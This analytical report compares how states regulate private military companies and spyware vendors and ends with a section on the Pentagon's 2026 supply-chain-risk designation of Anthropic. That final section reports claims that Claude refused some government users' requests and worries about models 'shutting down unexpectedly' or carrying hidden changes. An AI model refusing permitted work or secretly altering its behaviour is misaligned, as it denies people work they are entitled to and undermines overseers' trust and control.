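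A more basic objection is that most known buyers seem to want to use the tools at home. Intellexa's price list fits this, since targeting phones with foreign SIM cards costs extra. Google saw Intellexa's customers use elections and candidates as lures in Indonesia and Madagascar, and it also saw Predator used against an Egyptian politician who planned to run for president. Such uses give a government more power over its own citizens but do not weaken other states. Project Raven is an exception, because it spied on foreign rulers and officials as well as on dissidents.

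The known cases probably overstate the domestic share. Groups such as Citizen Lab and Amnesty mostly examine the phones of journalists, activists and opposition politicians, who have reason to publicise an attack. A government that finds foreign spyware on a minister's phone may prefer to keep quiet, to avoid embarrassment or because it uses the same product.

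## International rules for both industries: Montreux, Wassenaar and Pall Mall

A company that one state restricts can often move to another, as Intellexa's choice of home states shows, so governments have tried to agree on common rules. For military companies, they wrote the Montreux Document in 2008 and are still negotiating a UN instrument. For spyware, they extended the Wassenaar Arrangement's export-control list to cover it in 2013, and Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024. Only the export controls are legally binding, through national and EU law.

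### The Montreux Document

Switzerland and the ICRC began the talks in 2006, when many people believed that contractors in Iraq worked in a legal vacuum. Seventeen governments agreed on the text in September 2008. They included the United States, Britain and China, and also Angola, Sierra Leone and Iraq, where such companies had worked. According to its preface, reprinted in ICRC's *The Montreux Document* (2009), it is not legally binding and creates no new obligations. The first part restates existing law for three kinds of state:

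- The contracting state, or client, keeps its own obligations when it hires a company. It must make sure the staff know the laws of war, and it must prevent and punish violations. It owes reparations for abuses that count as its own acts.
- The territorial state, where the company operates, must do what is in its power to make the company respect those laws.
- The home state has the same duty towards companies of its nationality. If a company registers in one country and has its main management in another, the country of management is the home state.

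All three must also prosecute people suspected of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions, whatever their nationality, or hand them over for trial.

Some of these duties are narrow. A client may not give a company the few tasks that the laws of war explicitly reserve for the state, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. Interrogation is not one of them, so CACI's contract at Abu Ghraib would probably have been permissible. The document also uses the ICJ's strict effective-control test to decide when a company's crimes count as the client's.

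The second part recommends good practices, such as licensing companies, vetting them before hiring and monitoring their work. Sixty-one states and three international organisations now support the text, according to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*. Russia and the UAE are not among the supporters. Tóth (2025), writing on the blog of the industry's code-of-conduct association, notes that some endorsing states never passed laws to regulate these companies.

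### The industry's own code

The Montreux Document addresses states, so companies, governments and civil-society groups wrote a matching code for the firms. Fifty-eight companies signed this International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers in November 2010. Under the code, guards may fire at people only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to stop a crime that gravely threatens life. Guards may question detainees only if a state has specifically hired their company to do so. Companies must also vet and train their staff, report incidents and offer a complaints procedure.

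Since 2013 ICoCA, an association in Geneva, has certified and monitored member companies and received complaints about them. Governments, companies and civil-society groups have equal numbers of seats on its board. If a company breaks the code, the association first asks it to put things right. The board can suspend or expel a company that fails to do so, but cannot fine it, compensate victims or stop it from trading. Expulsion therefore hurts a company mainly when its clients insist on membership. In a statement on the UN talks, ICoCA (2025) called for "effective regulation, backed by voluntary standards and credible oversight", rather than offering the code as a substitute for law.

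The code suits companies that guard embassies and convoys. A company that sells combat has little reason to join, since it could not do its work under the code's limits on force.

### The UN draft instrument

The UN has been trying to write stronger rules for over a decade. Its experts on mercenaries prepared a *Draft of a possible Convention on Private Military and Security Companies* (2011), but Western governments, which host many of the largest companies, opposed a treaty. In 2017 the Human Rights Council set up a new working group to draft a framework "without prejudging the nature thereof", which leaves open whether the framework will be legally binding.

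The fourth draft, which states discussed in April 2025, contained a strict list of prohibited activities. Tóth explains that it barred states from hiring companies to fight, take prisoners or interrogate detainees. If the draft had been a treaty in force at the time, it would have outlawed both Executive Outcomes' campaigns and CACI's work at Abu Ghraib. It also covered state-owned companies, which the Montreux Document does not mention. An earlier version had listed "State functions" that governments must keep for themselves, but states could not agree on what those were.

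The group considered a revised fifth draft when it met on 27–30 April 2026. *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026), from the Geneva security governance centre DCAF, reports that some states thought the draft's proposals conflicted with their domestic law or existing treaty obligations, while others feared needless burdens on companies that operate lawfully. The group's mandate ran until October 2026, according to Global Survivors Fund's *Towards an international legal framework* (2025). The Council of Europe's *Addressing risks to human rights and the rule of law* (2025) notes that members had still not settled the draft's legal status in December 2025. Tóth suspects that many states are comfortable without a binding rule, which would fit the failure of the 2011 convention.

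Nikoloz Mosidze's analysis, summarised in the Geneva Academy's *New Working Paper Identifies Regulatory Gaps in UN Draft Instrument*, also found gaps in the fifth draft. He recommends that it clearly cover subcontractors and work at sea, including ships that serve as floating armouries. He calls for companies to keep records of their weapons and for safeguards to stop those weapons from reaching others.

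Surveillance is a larger omission. *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies*, from Privacy International, argues that the draft does not reflect how much these companies now rely on surveillance technology, and proposes rules modelled on the draft's treatment of weapons. The group also counts any company that provides surveillance services for military or security purposes as a private military and security company. By that definition, the instrument could cover a spyware vendor such as NSO, which ran part of Poland's system itself. That would put both industries under one set of rules, but it would also give states that host spyware vendors a new reason to resist the instrument.

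### Wassenaar and the security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). Members agree to require export licences for everything on the lists, but each decides for itself whether to grant one. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive Arab governments, the members added a control on "intrusion software".

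The Wassenaar states defined intrusion software as software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. They placed export controls on the systems that create, deliver or command this software, and on the technology for developing it. They left the software itself uncontrolled, partly because controlling it would have made a traveller with an infected phone an exporter.

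Security researchers objected mainly to the control on technology, which in export law includes know-how. A researcher who finds a flaw in a browser often writes an exploit to prove the flaw is real, then explains the exploit to the browser's maker, who may be in another country. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software and so need a licence. An email between two offices of the same security company could need one too.

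The dispute peaked in May 2015, when the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the control. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences, and Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan over legal uncertainty. The department dropped the proposal, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate the control. The researchers had a good case, but part of the problem was the American draft, which was stricter than the Wassenaar text. EU countries had applied that text since the end of 2014 with much less protest.

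In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology shared to disclose a flaw or respond to a cyberattack. They also excluded software that only delivers updates authorised by a device's owner. The American rules, which make an exception for most ordinary security work, took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

Israel applies the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists through its own export law but is not a member. Russia is a member and can block new controls because every change requires consensus.

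### What the EU added in 2021

EU law makes the Wassenaar lists binding on exporters in all member states, including Cyprus, which does not belong to the Arrangement. A 2021 regulation extended the controls to unlisted cyber-surveillance products. An exporter needs a licence for such a product if the authorities warn that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war. An exporter whose own checks reveal such a use must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The EU must publish yearly figures on surveillance exports.

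National authorities can enforce these rules when they want to. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, the year after leaked files exposed its customers. In 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But governments still make the licensing decisions, as Greece did for Predator.

### The Pall Mall Process

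Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in London in February 2024 to deal with "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities", which include spyware, exploits and hackers for hire. It does not cover tools that governments build themselves. Its first main result was a voluntary code for states in April 2025. Twenty-one governments supported the code at its launch, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Communiqué conjoint de la France et du Royaume-Uni*, and the number has since risen to 27. Supporters include the United States, Italy and three countries that have had spyware scandals: Greece, Hungary and Poland.

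Under the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025), supporters say they will:

- consider the risk of repression before licensing an export, and limit each licence to a named user and a lawful purpose;
- assess how vendors behave before buying from them;
- record who authorises the use of these tools, and have a court or another independent body review it;
- find ways to impose costs on people and companies involved in abuse, such as prosecution or financial restrictions;
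- help victims and provide ways to seek redress.

Many of the commitments are weaker than this list suggests. Of the code's 47 listed practices, 17 commit governments only to "exploring opportunities" to act. These include excluding irresponsible vendors from government contracts and keeping former government hackers from misusing their skills, the problem that DarkMatter exposed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Next phase of Pall Mall Process begins* adds that the code does not ban purchases of high-risk spyware. It also warns that controls on researchers could lead to restrictive licensing, a concern that critics of Wassenaar raised too.

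Several important states have not endorsed the Pall Mall code. Lawfare notes that Cyprus and the UAE backed only the 2024 declaration, while Israel and Spain endorsed neither document. India, which is also home to vendors, does not take part in the process, according to *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at a German policy institute, told Panagiotopoulos that the organisers deliberately began with a small group of like-minded states because larger diplomatic efforts had produced little. This approach may make agreement easier, but it leaves out Israel, whose government licenses NSO.

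In 2026 Britain and France held quarterly workshops for the code's supporters, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute published Brockmann's *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* to help them license these tools. At a conference on 11 November, 14 governments endorsed a second set of guidelines, this time for companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 43 countries sent representatives. Under the guidelines, vendors should vet their customers, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. They need only "consider" remedies for victims, and a company that ignores the guidelines faces no penalty.

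Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, that civil-society groups had wanted more, including mandatory kill switches to shut down a tool after abuse. A remote switch would be a stronger safeguard than a promise, but it would give the vendor some control over a client's system. Governments that already fear spying by their suppliers might refuse to buy a tool with one.

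The lawyer Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, has a more basic objection. She told Panagiotopoulos that the process moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. But governments were buying spyware long before 2024, and a government that admits using it is at least easier to question about its safeguards. Her criticism is stronger against the code's vague standard of "responsible" use, which lets a government call its own surveillance responsible.

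### The tracks side by side

| | Whom it binds | Who checks | What a breach costs | Main exporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document | Nobody beyond existing law | No inspector; states compare practice in a forum | Nothing under the document itself | US, Britain and South Africa in; Russia and UAE out |
| International Code of Conduct | Companies that join | ICoCA | Suspension or expulsion | Mainly security companies, not combat firms |
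| UN draft instrument | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Still negotiating |
| Wassenaar control | Exporters, through national law | National licensing authorities | National penalties | US and Italy in; Israel out but applies the lists |
| EU dual-use regulation | Member states and exporters in the EU | National licensing authorities | National penalties | Covers Italy, Greece, Spain and Cyprus |
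| Pall Mall code and guidelines | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | US and Italy in; Israel, India and Spain out |

Of these international rules, only the export controls can lead to a prison sentence. But the exporter's own government enforces them, and it may want the sale to go ahead for diplomatic reasons, as Israel did with Saudi Arabia.

### Codes and contracts

There is little evidence that the voluntary codes have changed conduct. The clearest legal result is in Switzerland, which since 2015 has banned companies based there from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad. It also requires security companies that work abroad to sign the industry's code. Paulus says that drafting the Pall Mall code started new debates within governments, but that is not a change in their use of spyware. *Cyber mercenaries*, published by a group of technology companies called the Cybersecurity Tech Accord,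 concludes that international efforts have not slowed the market's growth. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Starks that countries are taking steps at home but nobody has a clear way to track them.

A client's contract terms can have a more direct effect, because a company that ignores them may lose its income. After the Nisour Square shootings, the State Department put its own agents and video cameras on Blackwater's convoys and agreed with the Defense Department on common rules for security contractors. In July 2009, before the industry's code existed, the US inspector general for Iraq reconstruction reported that field commanders saw better control and coordination of these contractors. However, the report relied on commanders' opinions, and fighting in Iraq had declined by then, so guards had fewer occasions to shoot.

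Contracts can also give a voluntary code some force. The Defense Department later required its security contractors to meet an industry standard that outside auditors can check them against. The State Department made ICoCA membership a condition for guarding its diplomats, so a company that guards them could lose a major customer if ICoCA expelled it. Starks reports that Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wants governments to attach binding conditions to spyware purchases too.

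This works only if the client wants restraint. The United States had reason to stop its guards from killing Iraqi civilians because the killings damaged relations with the Iraqi government. GSSG, by contrast, used its contract with a Colombian recruit to keep him quiet. With spyware, the client chooses the targets, so its contract with the vendor does little to protect them. The promise that Israel requires from Pegasus buyers did not protect the Polish opposition. Pressure has to come from the vendor, its home state or another large customer that refuses to buy from companies whose clients abuse their products.

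## What the military and spyware cases have in common and where they differ

States licensed, hired, disowned and punished these companies in many combinations, and few of the companies have disappeared entirely.

| Firm | Licence | Use | Denial | Sanction | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Outcomes | South Africa required none until 1998 | Fought rebels for Angola and Sierra Leone | The firm denied that its men fought in Angola | None on the firm | Closed in 1998; its founder revived the name in 2020 |
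| Sandline | No formal licence | Worked for Papua New Guinea and Sierra Leone's exiled president | British ministers denied approving its arms shipment | Customs investigation, no charges | Closed in 2004 |
| MPRI | US State Department | Trained the Croatian and Bosnian armies | The firm denied helping to plan the Krajina offensive | None | Absorbed into larger contractors |
| Blackwater | Iraq refused it one in 2009 | Guarded US diplomats | None by its client | Prison for four guards, whom Trump pardoned | Renamed twice, now part of Constellis |
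| CACI | No export licence, as its client was the US government | Interrogated prisoners for the US Army | The firm denied complicity in abuse | $42 million verdict, which judges threw out in 2026 | Large US government contractor |
| Wagner | Illegal under Russian law | Fought for Russia in Ukraine, Syria and Africa | Russia denied any link for years | Western sanctions; British terrorist listing | Africa Corps has replaced it in much of Africa |
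| GSSG and its recruiters | Emirati, as a security company | Appear to have supplied Colombians to the RSF | The UAE denies any role | First two rounds of US sanctions hit recruiters, not GSSG | GSSG still in business; Fénix replaced A4SI |
| NSO | Israel | Sold Pegasus to Poland, Saudi Arabia and many others | NSO denies seeing clients' data | US Entity List; $4.4 million judgment, under appeal | Under American investors |
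| Paragon | Israel | Sold Graphite to Italy and ICE | Italy denied targeting a journalist | None; ICE paused its contract for most of a year | Under American owners |
| Intellexa | Greece, for Madagascar | Sold to at least eight governments | Greece denied using Predator | US sanctions; Greek convictions, under appeal | Still selling in late 2025 |
| DarkMatter | None for its American managers | Hacked phones for the UAE | Emiratis launched attacks so that the Americans could deny it | Three managers agreed to pay $1.7 million | Digital14, another Emirati firm, took over much of its business |
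| Trenchant | US export rules apply | Built exploits for the US and its allies | None | Prison for the manager who stole its tools | Part of L3Harris |

Five generalisations fit many of these cases. None holds without exception, and the one about states taking work in-house rests largely on Wagner.

### Licences follow foreign policy more than the buyer's conduct

Saudi Arabia's Pegasus licence is the best evidence for this. Israel renewed it even after Saudi agents murdered Jamal Khashoggi. The law under which Israel did so mentions foreign relations but not human rights. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2023 that Israel gave human rights too little weight in its licensing.

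The main exception also comes from Israel, which in 2021 reportedly dropped Saudi Arabia, the Emirates, Hungary and Poland from its list of permitted customers, although it had courted all four. But this happened soon after the United States blacklisted NSO, so officials may have worried less about the abuse than about American anger over it.

That ambiguity makes the generalisation hard to test, because its defenders can explain almost any refusal as foreign policy. A fair test would be a case in which a home state turned down a useful ally because of the ally's record, without pressure from a third country. None of these cases clearly meets that standard. The State Department came close when it refused to let MPRI work for Equatorial Guinea, but it later gave in to lobbying. Foreign policy also does little to explain why Greece licensed the export of Predator to Madagascar. Commercial interest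 or inattention seems a likelier reason.

### Conditions fail once the client has the product

Poland's anti-corruption bureau used Pegasus against the opposition's campaign chief, although Israel requires buyers to promise that they will pursue only terrorists and serious criminals. RUSI's *From Drones to Data* explains that vendors usually sell tools to clients "who then select targets and operate the tools independently". A vendor in that position can do little about abuse. But Smalley reported that Polish prosecutors found NSO had kept exclusive control of the server that infected phones. NSO therefore had some technical means of supervising its client, but good commercial reasons not to use them.

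Only the conditions that NSO built into the software seem to have held. Poland could not target Russian numbers, and NSO says that Pegasus does not work on American ones. Deibert and McKune (2026), in *Submission of the Citizen Lab*, cite reports that the software also spares numbers from Israel and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). They call these blocks a tacit admission that vendors expect misuse, and argue that protecting people according to national origin breaches the ban on discrimination in international human rights law. The first point is fair, though a home state might also want a block to avoid offending an ally. Most of the evidence that the blocks work comes from NSO and its clients.

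Armed guards are easier to supervise than spyware if the client wants to supervise them. After Nisour Square, the State Department put its own agents and cameras in Blackwater's convoys. Spyware can be programmed to check a target's country code, but a promise to pursue only criminals depends on the client's judgment of each target.

### Penalties fall on firms and middlemen

The first two rounds of US sanctions over Colombian fighters in Sudan named recruiters and other middlemen, but no Emiratis. In Greece, a court convicted four businesspeople over the Predator spyware after the Supreme Court had cleared the intelligence service.

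Poland is the strongest counterexample, because prosecutors there have charged former heads of state security agencies. Smalley reports that several of the parliamentary inquiry's criminal referrals also concern top officials of the former government. The justice minister alleges that Bogdan Święczkowski, then the national prosecutor, demanded recordings of Donald Tusk's lawyer and received weekly reports on his private conversations. However, a government of these officials' opponents ordered the investigation after the officials' party had lost power. In Papua New Guinea, soldiers and protesters, rather than a court, forced the prime minister aside for hiring Sandline.

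States penalize each other less often. Sudan broke off relations with the UAE but had little else to withhold. The United States has far more influence over the UAE than Sudan does, but also more to lose by using it. Freezing a recruiter's assets, by contrast, would do almost no diplomatic damage.

### Punished firms come back

Blackwater lost its main State Department contract in Iraq in 2009 and renamed itself Xe the same year. New owners bought it in 2010, renamed it Academi, and later merged it into Constellis, which still works for the US government. The Italian spyware maker Hacking Team also continued under a new owner and name. It became Memento Labs in 2019, and in 2025 the security company Kaspersky found its new spyware in use. DFRLab, which mapped 435 companies, investors and individuals in 42 countries, found that spyware vendors regularly change names and move between jurisdictions.

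A firm's people and contacts are often more valuable than its name, and they can move to new companies. Gee (2024), in *After Pegasus Was Blacklisted, Its CEO Swore Off Spyware*, found that NSO's former chief, Shalev Hulio, was involved in a network of cybersecurity ventures with former NSO colleagues. He has not necessarily returned to the spyware trade, since his best-known new company, Dream, sells protection against hacking.

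Germany's FinFisher is the best counterexample. Prosecutors searched its offices and tried to seize the money in its accounts, the company became insolvent in 2022, and no successor has come to light. Israel never tried to close NSO in this way. Whether a firm survives may depend more on its home state's support than on how severely foreign governments punish it.

### States take the work in-house when a supplier becomes a threat

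Russia replaced Wagner with Africa Corps after the mutiny, accepting the loss of private expertise that Johansen and Kruck expect when a state builds its own capacity. But Habtom shows that Russia was also creating new armed companies. In early 2023 the prime minister let a subsidiary of the state energy company Gazprom set up security firms, whose men later appeared in Ukraine. On 25 July, a month after the mutiny, parliament voted to let regional governors form paramilitary companies with state money and weapons. The EU (2025) still singled out Wagner as an increasingly destabilising force in a statement to the Human Rights Council.

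The United States is a clearer counterexample. It kept hiring contractors to guard diplomats after Nisour Square, and it kept buying exploits from companies after the thefts at Trenchant. According to Deibert and McKune, the government is cutting staff at the National Security Agency and its civilian cyber-defence agency while planning to rely more on companies for offensive operations.

The kind of threat a company poses to its client probably matters. Wagner threatened the Russian government with armed force when its men drove towards Moscow. A spyware vendor can't do that, but it can expose a client's secrets or cut off its supply of exploits. A government that bought spyware because it had no hackers of its own can't respond by taking the work in-house.

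### Where the industries differ

People in Darfur saw foreign fighters, some of whom filmed themselves, but nobody can watch spyware at work like this. Deibert and McKune point out that the client, the vendor and the home state all have reasons to keep a sale secret, and that the software is designed to erase its own traces. DCAF's *Understanding Private Surveillance Providers and Technologies* examines whether the rules for military companies could help regulate private surveillance. Deibert and McKune doubt that a body like ICoCA, the association that monitors security companies, could work for spyware.

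Their doubt is justified for outside monitors, who depend partly on complaints, because most victims never learn they were hacked. It is less justified for inspectors with legal powers. Polish experts learned a lot by examining the anti-corruption bureau's system, even though the surveillance had ended years earlier.

Defences against spyware can also work on a larger scale than any defence against armed men, because spyware has to get through products made by companies such as Apple and Meta, whose engineers can look for it. Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026) reports that tips from users led the company's investigators to NSO-linked attempts to trick people into opening malicious links, and that Meta published the web addresses so that people could check their messages on any service. It also reports that Apple issued a security update for over a billion devices after Citizen Lab discovered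 one zero-day.

Manpower limits what a military company can sell. A few hundred Executive Outcomes men could relieve Freetown, but another war would have needed more men, and the protection ended when they went home. Spyware costs almost nothing to copy. A vendor still needs servers, support staff and fresh exploits, but the ten-phone limit in Intellexa's offer mainly served to set the price. Theft is also harder to notice when the owner keeps the original, as Trenchant did after Peter Williams sold its exploits.

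Each additional spyware target increases the risk that someone will discover the exploit, and a single fix can then disable it for every client. Deibert and McKune suggest laws that would penalise a vendor by making it disclose the flaws it uses once investigators have established misuse. Disclosure would hurt the vendor more than most fines, and no home state could quietly reverse it. But police would also lose the tool for lawful investigations, so governments that buy spyware are unlikely to pass such a law. Deibert and McKune also suggest compulsory insurance for vendors, because hacked users and the platforms they rely on now bear most of the trade's costs. They raise the idea of capping each client state's active licences because human rights law requires invasive surveillance to remain exceptional.

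The industries also differ in who can sue. A military company's victims usually have to sue on their own, as the three Iraqis did in their 18-year case against CACI. Individual victims of spyware have fared little better, as the staff of El Faro found. But spyware also harms large companies that have money, technical evidence and legal claims of their own. WhatsApp could sue because NSO had misused its servers, and NSO's work for governments did not give it immunity. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal group, had warned that granting NSO immunity could give spyware firms an "effectively impenetrable shield".

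A corporate plaintiff is an imperfect substitute for the victims. The jury compensated WhatsApp for its own losses but did not compensate the people whose phones NSO's clients had attacked. Apple dropped its suit to protect its security information. A judgment for one platform also leaves the others exposed. According to Meta, NSO's chief executive confirmed in court that the company also looks for ways into phones through browsers and operating systems.

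### What a sample of scandals can show

Most of these cases became public because something went wrong. In one, Sudanese fighters ambushed a convoy and found a Colombian's passport; in another, researchers found Pegasus on an activist's phone. Clients that keep to their licences and officials who refuse sales attract no such attention. Lawfare notes that secrecy covers vendors, buyers and licensing decisions, so governments make policy with limited data.

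The known scandals involve only a small part of either industry. Of the 49 spyware vendors among DFRLab's 435 entities, only a few have faced a court or an official inquiry. Tens of thousands of security contractors worked in Iraq, but the best-known prosecution concerned one convoy. The Carnegie Endowment cites research showing that more than 2,000 American law-enforcement agencies have bought tools to extract data from seized phones. It considers these tools at least comparable to spyware in intrusiveness, yet most of their use never makes the news. Some of this unreported use must be ordinary police work, and some may be abuse that nobody noticed.

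The missing cases affect the generalisations in different ways. If Israel often refuses bad customers in secret, its licensing looks more political than it is. Punished firms may also seem to return more often than they do, because reporters are more likely to cover a company that reopens under a new name than one that closes for good. But the known cases probably understate how well denial works, because they exclude operations that stayed secret.

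These cases are a biased sample, but they can still disprove universal claims. Poland's use of Pegasus shows that a licence and a signed promise do not reliably prevent political spying, and NSO's case shows that a firm can survive a US blacklisting. The sample cannot show how often licensed clients abuse what they buy, or whether licensed firms behave better than unlicensed ones.

Poland comes closest to providing a rate of improper targeting, because prosecutors counted everyone the authorities targeted, not just those who had their phones checked. By December 2026 they had recognised about 8 percent of the targets as victims. The true share of improper targets could be much higher, since some of the others may also have valid claims. Even the true share would be a poor guide to other spyware clients, because Poland opened its investigation after evidence of abuse had come out.

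## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a supplier that sets limits on use

The US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after months of argument over the company's bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. According to *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026), the label usually goes to firms suspected of ties to hostile governments. The department applied it under two different laws, and two federal courts have reached opposite results.

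### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling around the same time.

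Anthropic's rules for military customers were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded the two disputed uses. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude to do, so it relied on the customer's word, much as Israel did with buyers of Pegasus.

In autumn 2025 the department planned to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.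 Both sides also argued in public. In a long essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he repeated the point to the New York Times.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

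The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban covered Amazon and Google, which hold military contracts and supply Anthropic with computing power. The formal notices reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying the two sides were "very close here".

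### Two laws and two results

A supply-chain risk designation limits whom a company can sell to, whereas the Entity List restricts its purchases. Congress passed the older of the two laws behind such designations in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left military systems open to sabotage. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that challenges under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

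| | 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation on 26 March | Three judges refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Lin struck it down on 27 August | The same three upheld it, 2–1, on 25 September |
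| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

The two rulings can coexist because Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin also struck down, were not before the D.C. Circuit. The department may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but civilian agencies may use Claude, and contractors may use it in their other business. In June, the Commerce Department issued a separate export directive against Anthropic under different powers.

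### Why the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which violates the First Amendment. The main evidence was a four-page memo by Michael, the only analysis behind the designation. Michael wrote that the company had gone from a manageable business problem to an "unacceptable national security threat", partly because it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Once a plaintiff shows that speech was a substantial motive, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing regardless of the speech, and Lin held that the government had not proved this.

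She also found that Anthropic had a right to answer the accusation before the government acted on it. An answer might have made a difference, because the memo's central claim was wrong. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave uncontradicted evidence that a deployed model is static and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. To change anything, Anthropic has to supply a new model, which the department and outside cloud companies test first.

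In court the government dropped the claim about deployed models and argued that a future version might contain hidden changes that testing would miss. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department could not inspect them like hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. The same is true of competitors' models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect, so its argument rested only on its distrust of the company. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 law's definition of a supply-chain risk, and the department admitted that it had skipped required procedures.

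She thought the government's behaviour contradicted its stated fear, because it had considered compelling Anthropic to supply Claude and went on negotiating after the designation. A government can want a product and still regard the seller's conditions as dangerous, which makes part of this less contradictory. But the government's behaviour is much harder to explain if officials really believed that Anthropic might sabotage its own model.

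### Why the Washington court disagreed

In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, was similarly deferential in a September opinion, holding that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk under the 2018 law.

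*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the grounds for the ruling. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a current overseas operation. On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

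Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This is a better argument than Michael's claim about remote control, because a developer can train a model to refuse certain tasks before anyone deploys it. But the known examples are weak. The government's briefs in San Francisco relied repeatedly on Claude's refusal of some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than the one built for national-security work, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection.

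Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk at all. At the hearing in May, she had said, "I do not see any evidence of maliciousness", and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports. Katsas and Rao were more concerned at that hearing about the unpredictability of the technology, which Rao called "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

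The wording of the laws explains part of the split. The 2018 law refers to "any person", where the other refers to "an adversary", so it is easier to apply to an American company with no foreign ties. But the 2018 law also refers to sabotage and to maliciously adding unwanted functions, and a supplier that openly states its conditions does neither. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

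The courts also disagreed about motive, and each had evidence for its view. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, because he tied the designation to the contract term and made the threat before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had been publicly criticising the department's position for weeks by then, and Michael's memo lists the company's public statements among its reasons. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If so, signing would not have removed the risk. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity probably made the punishment harsher.

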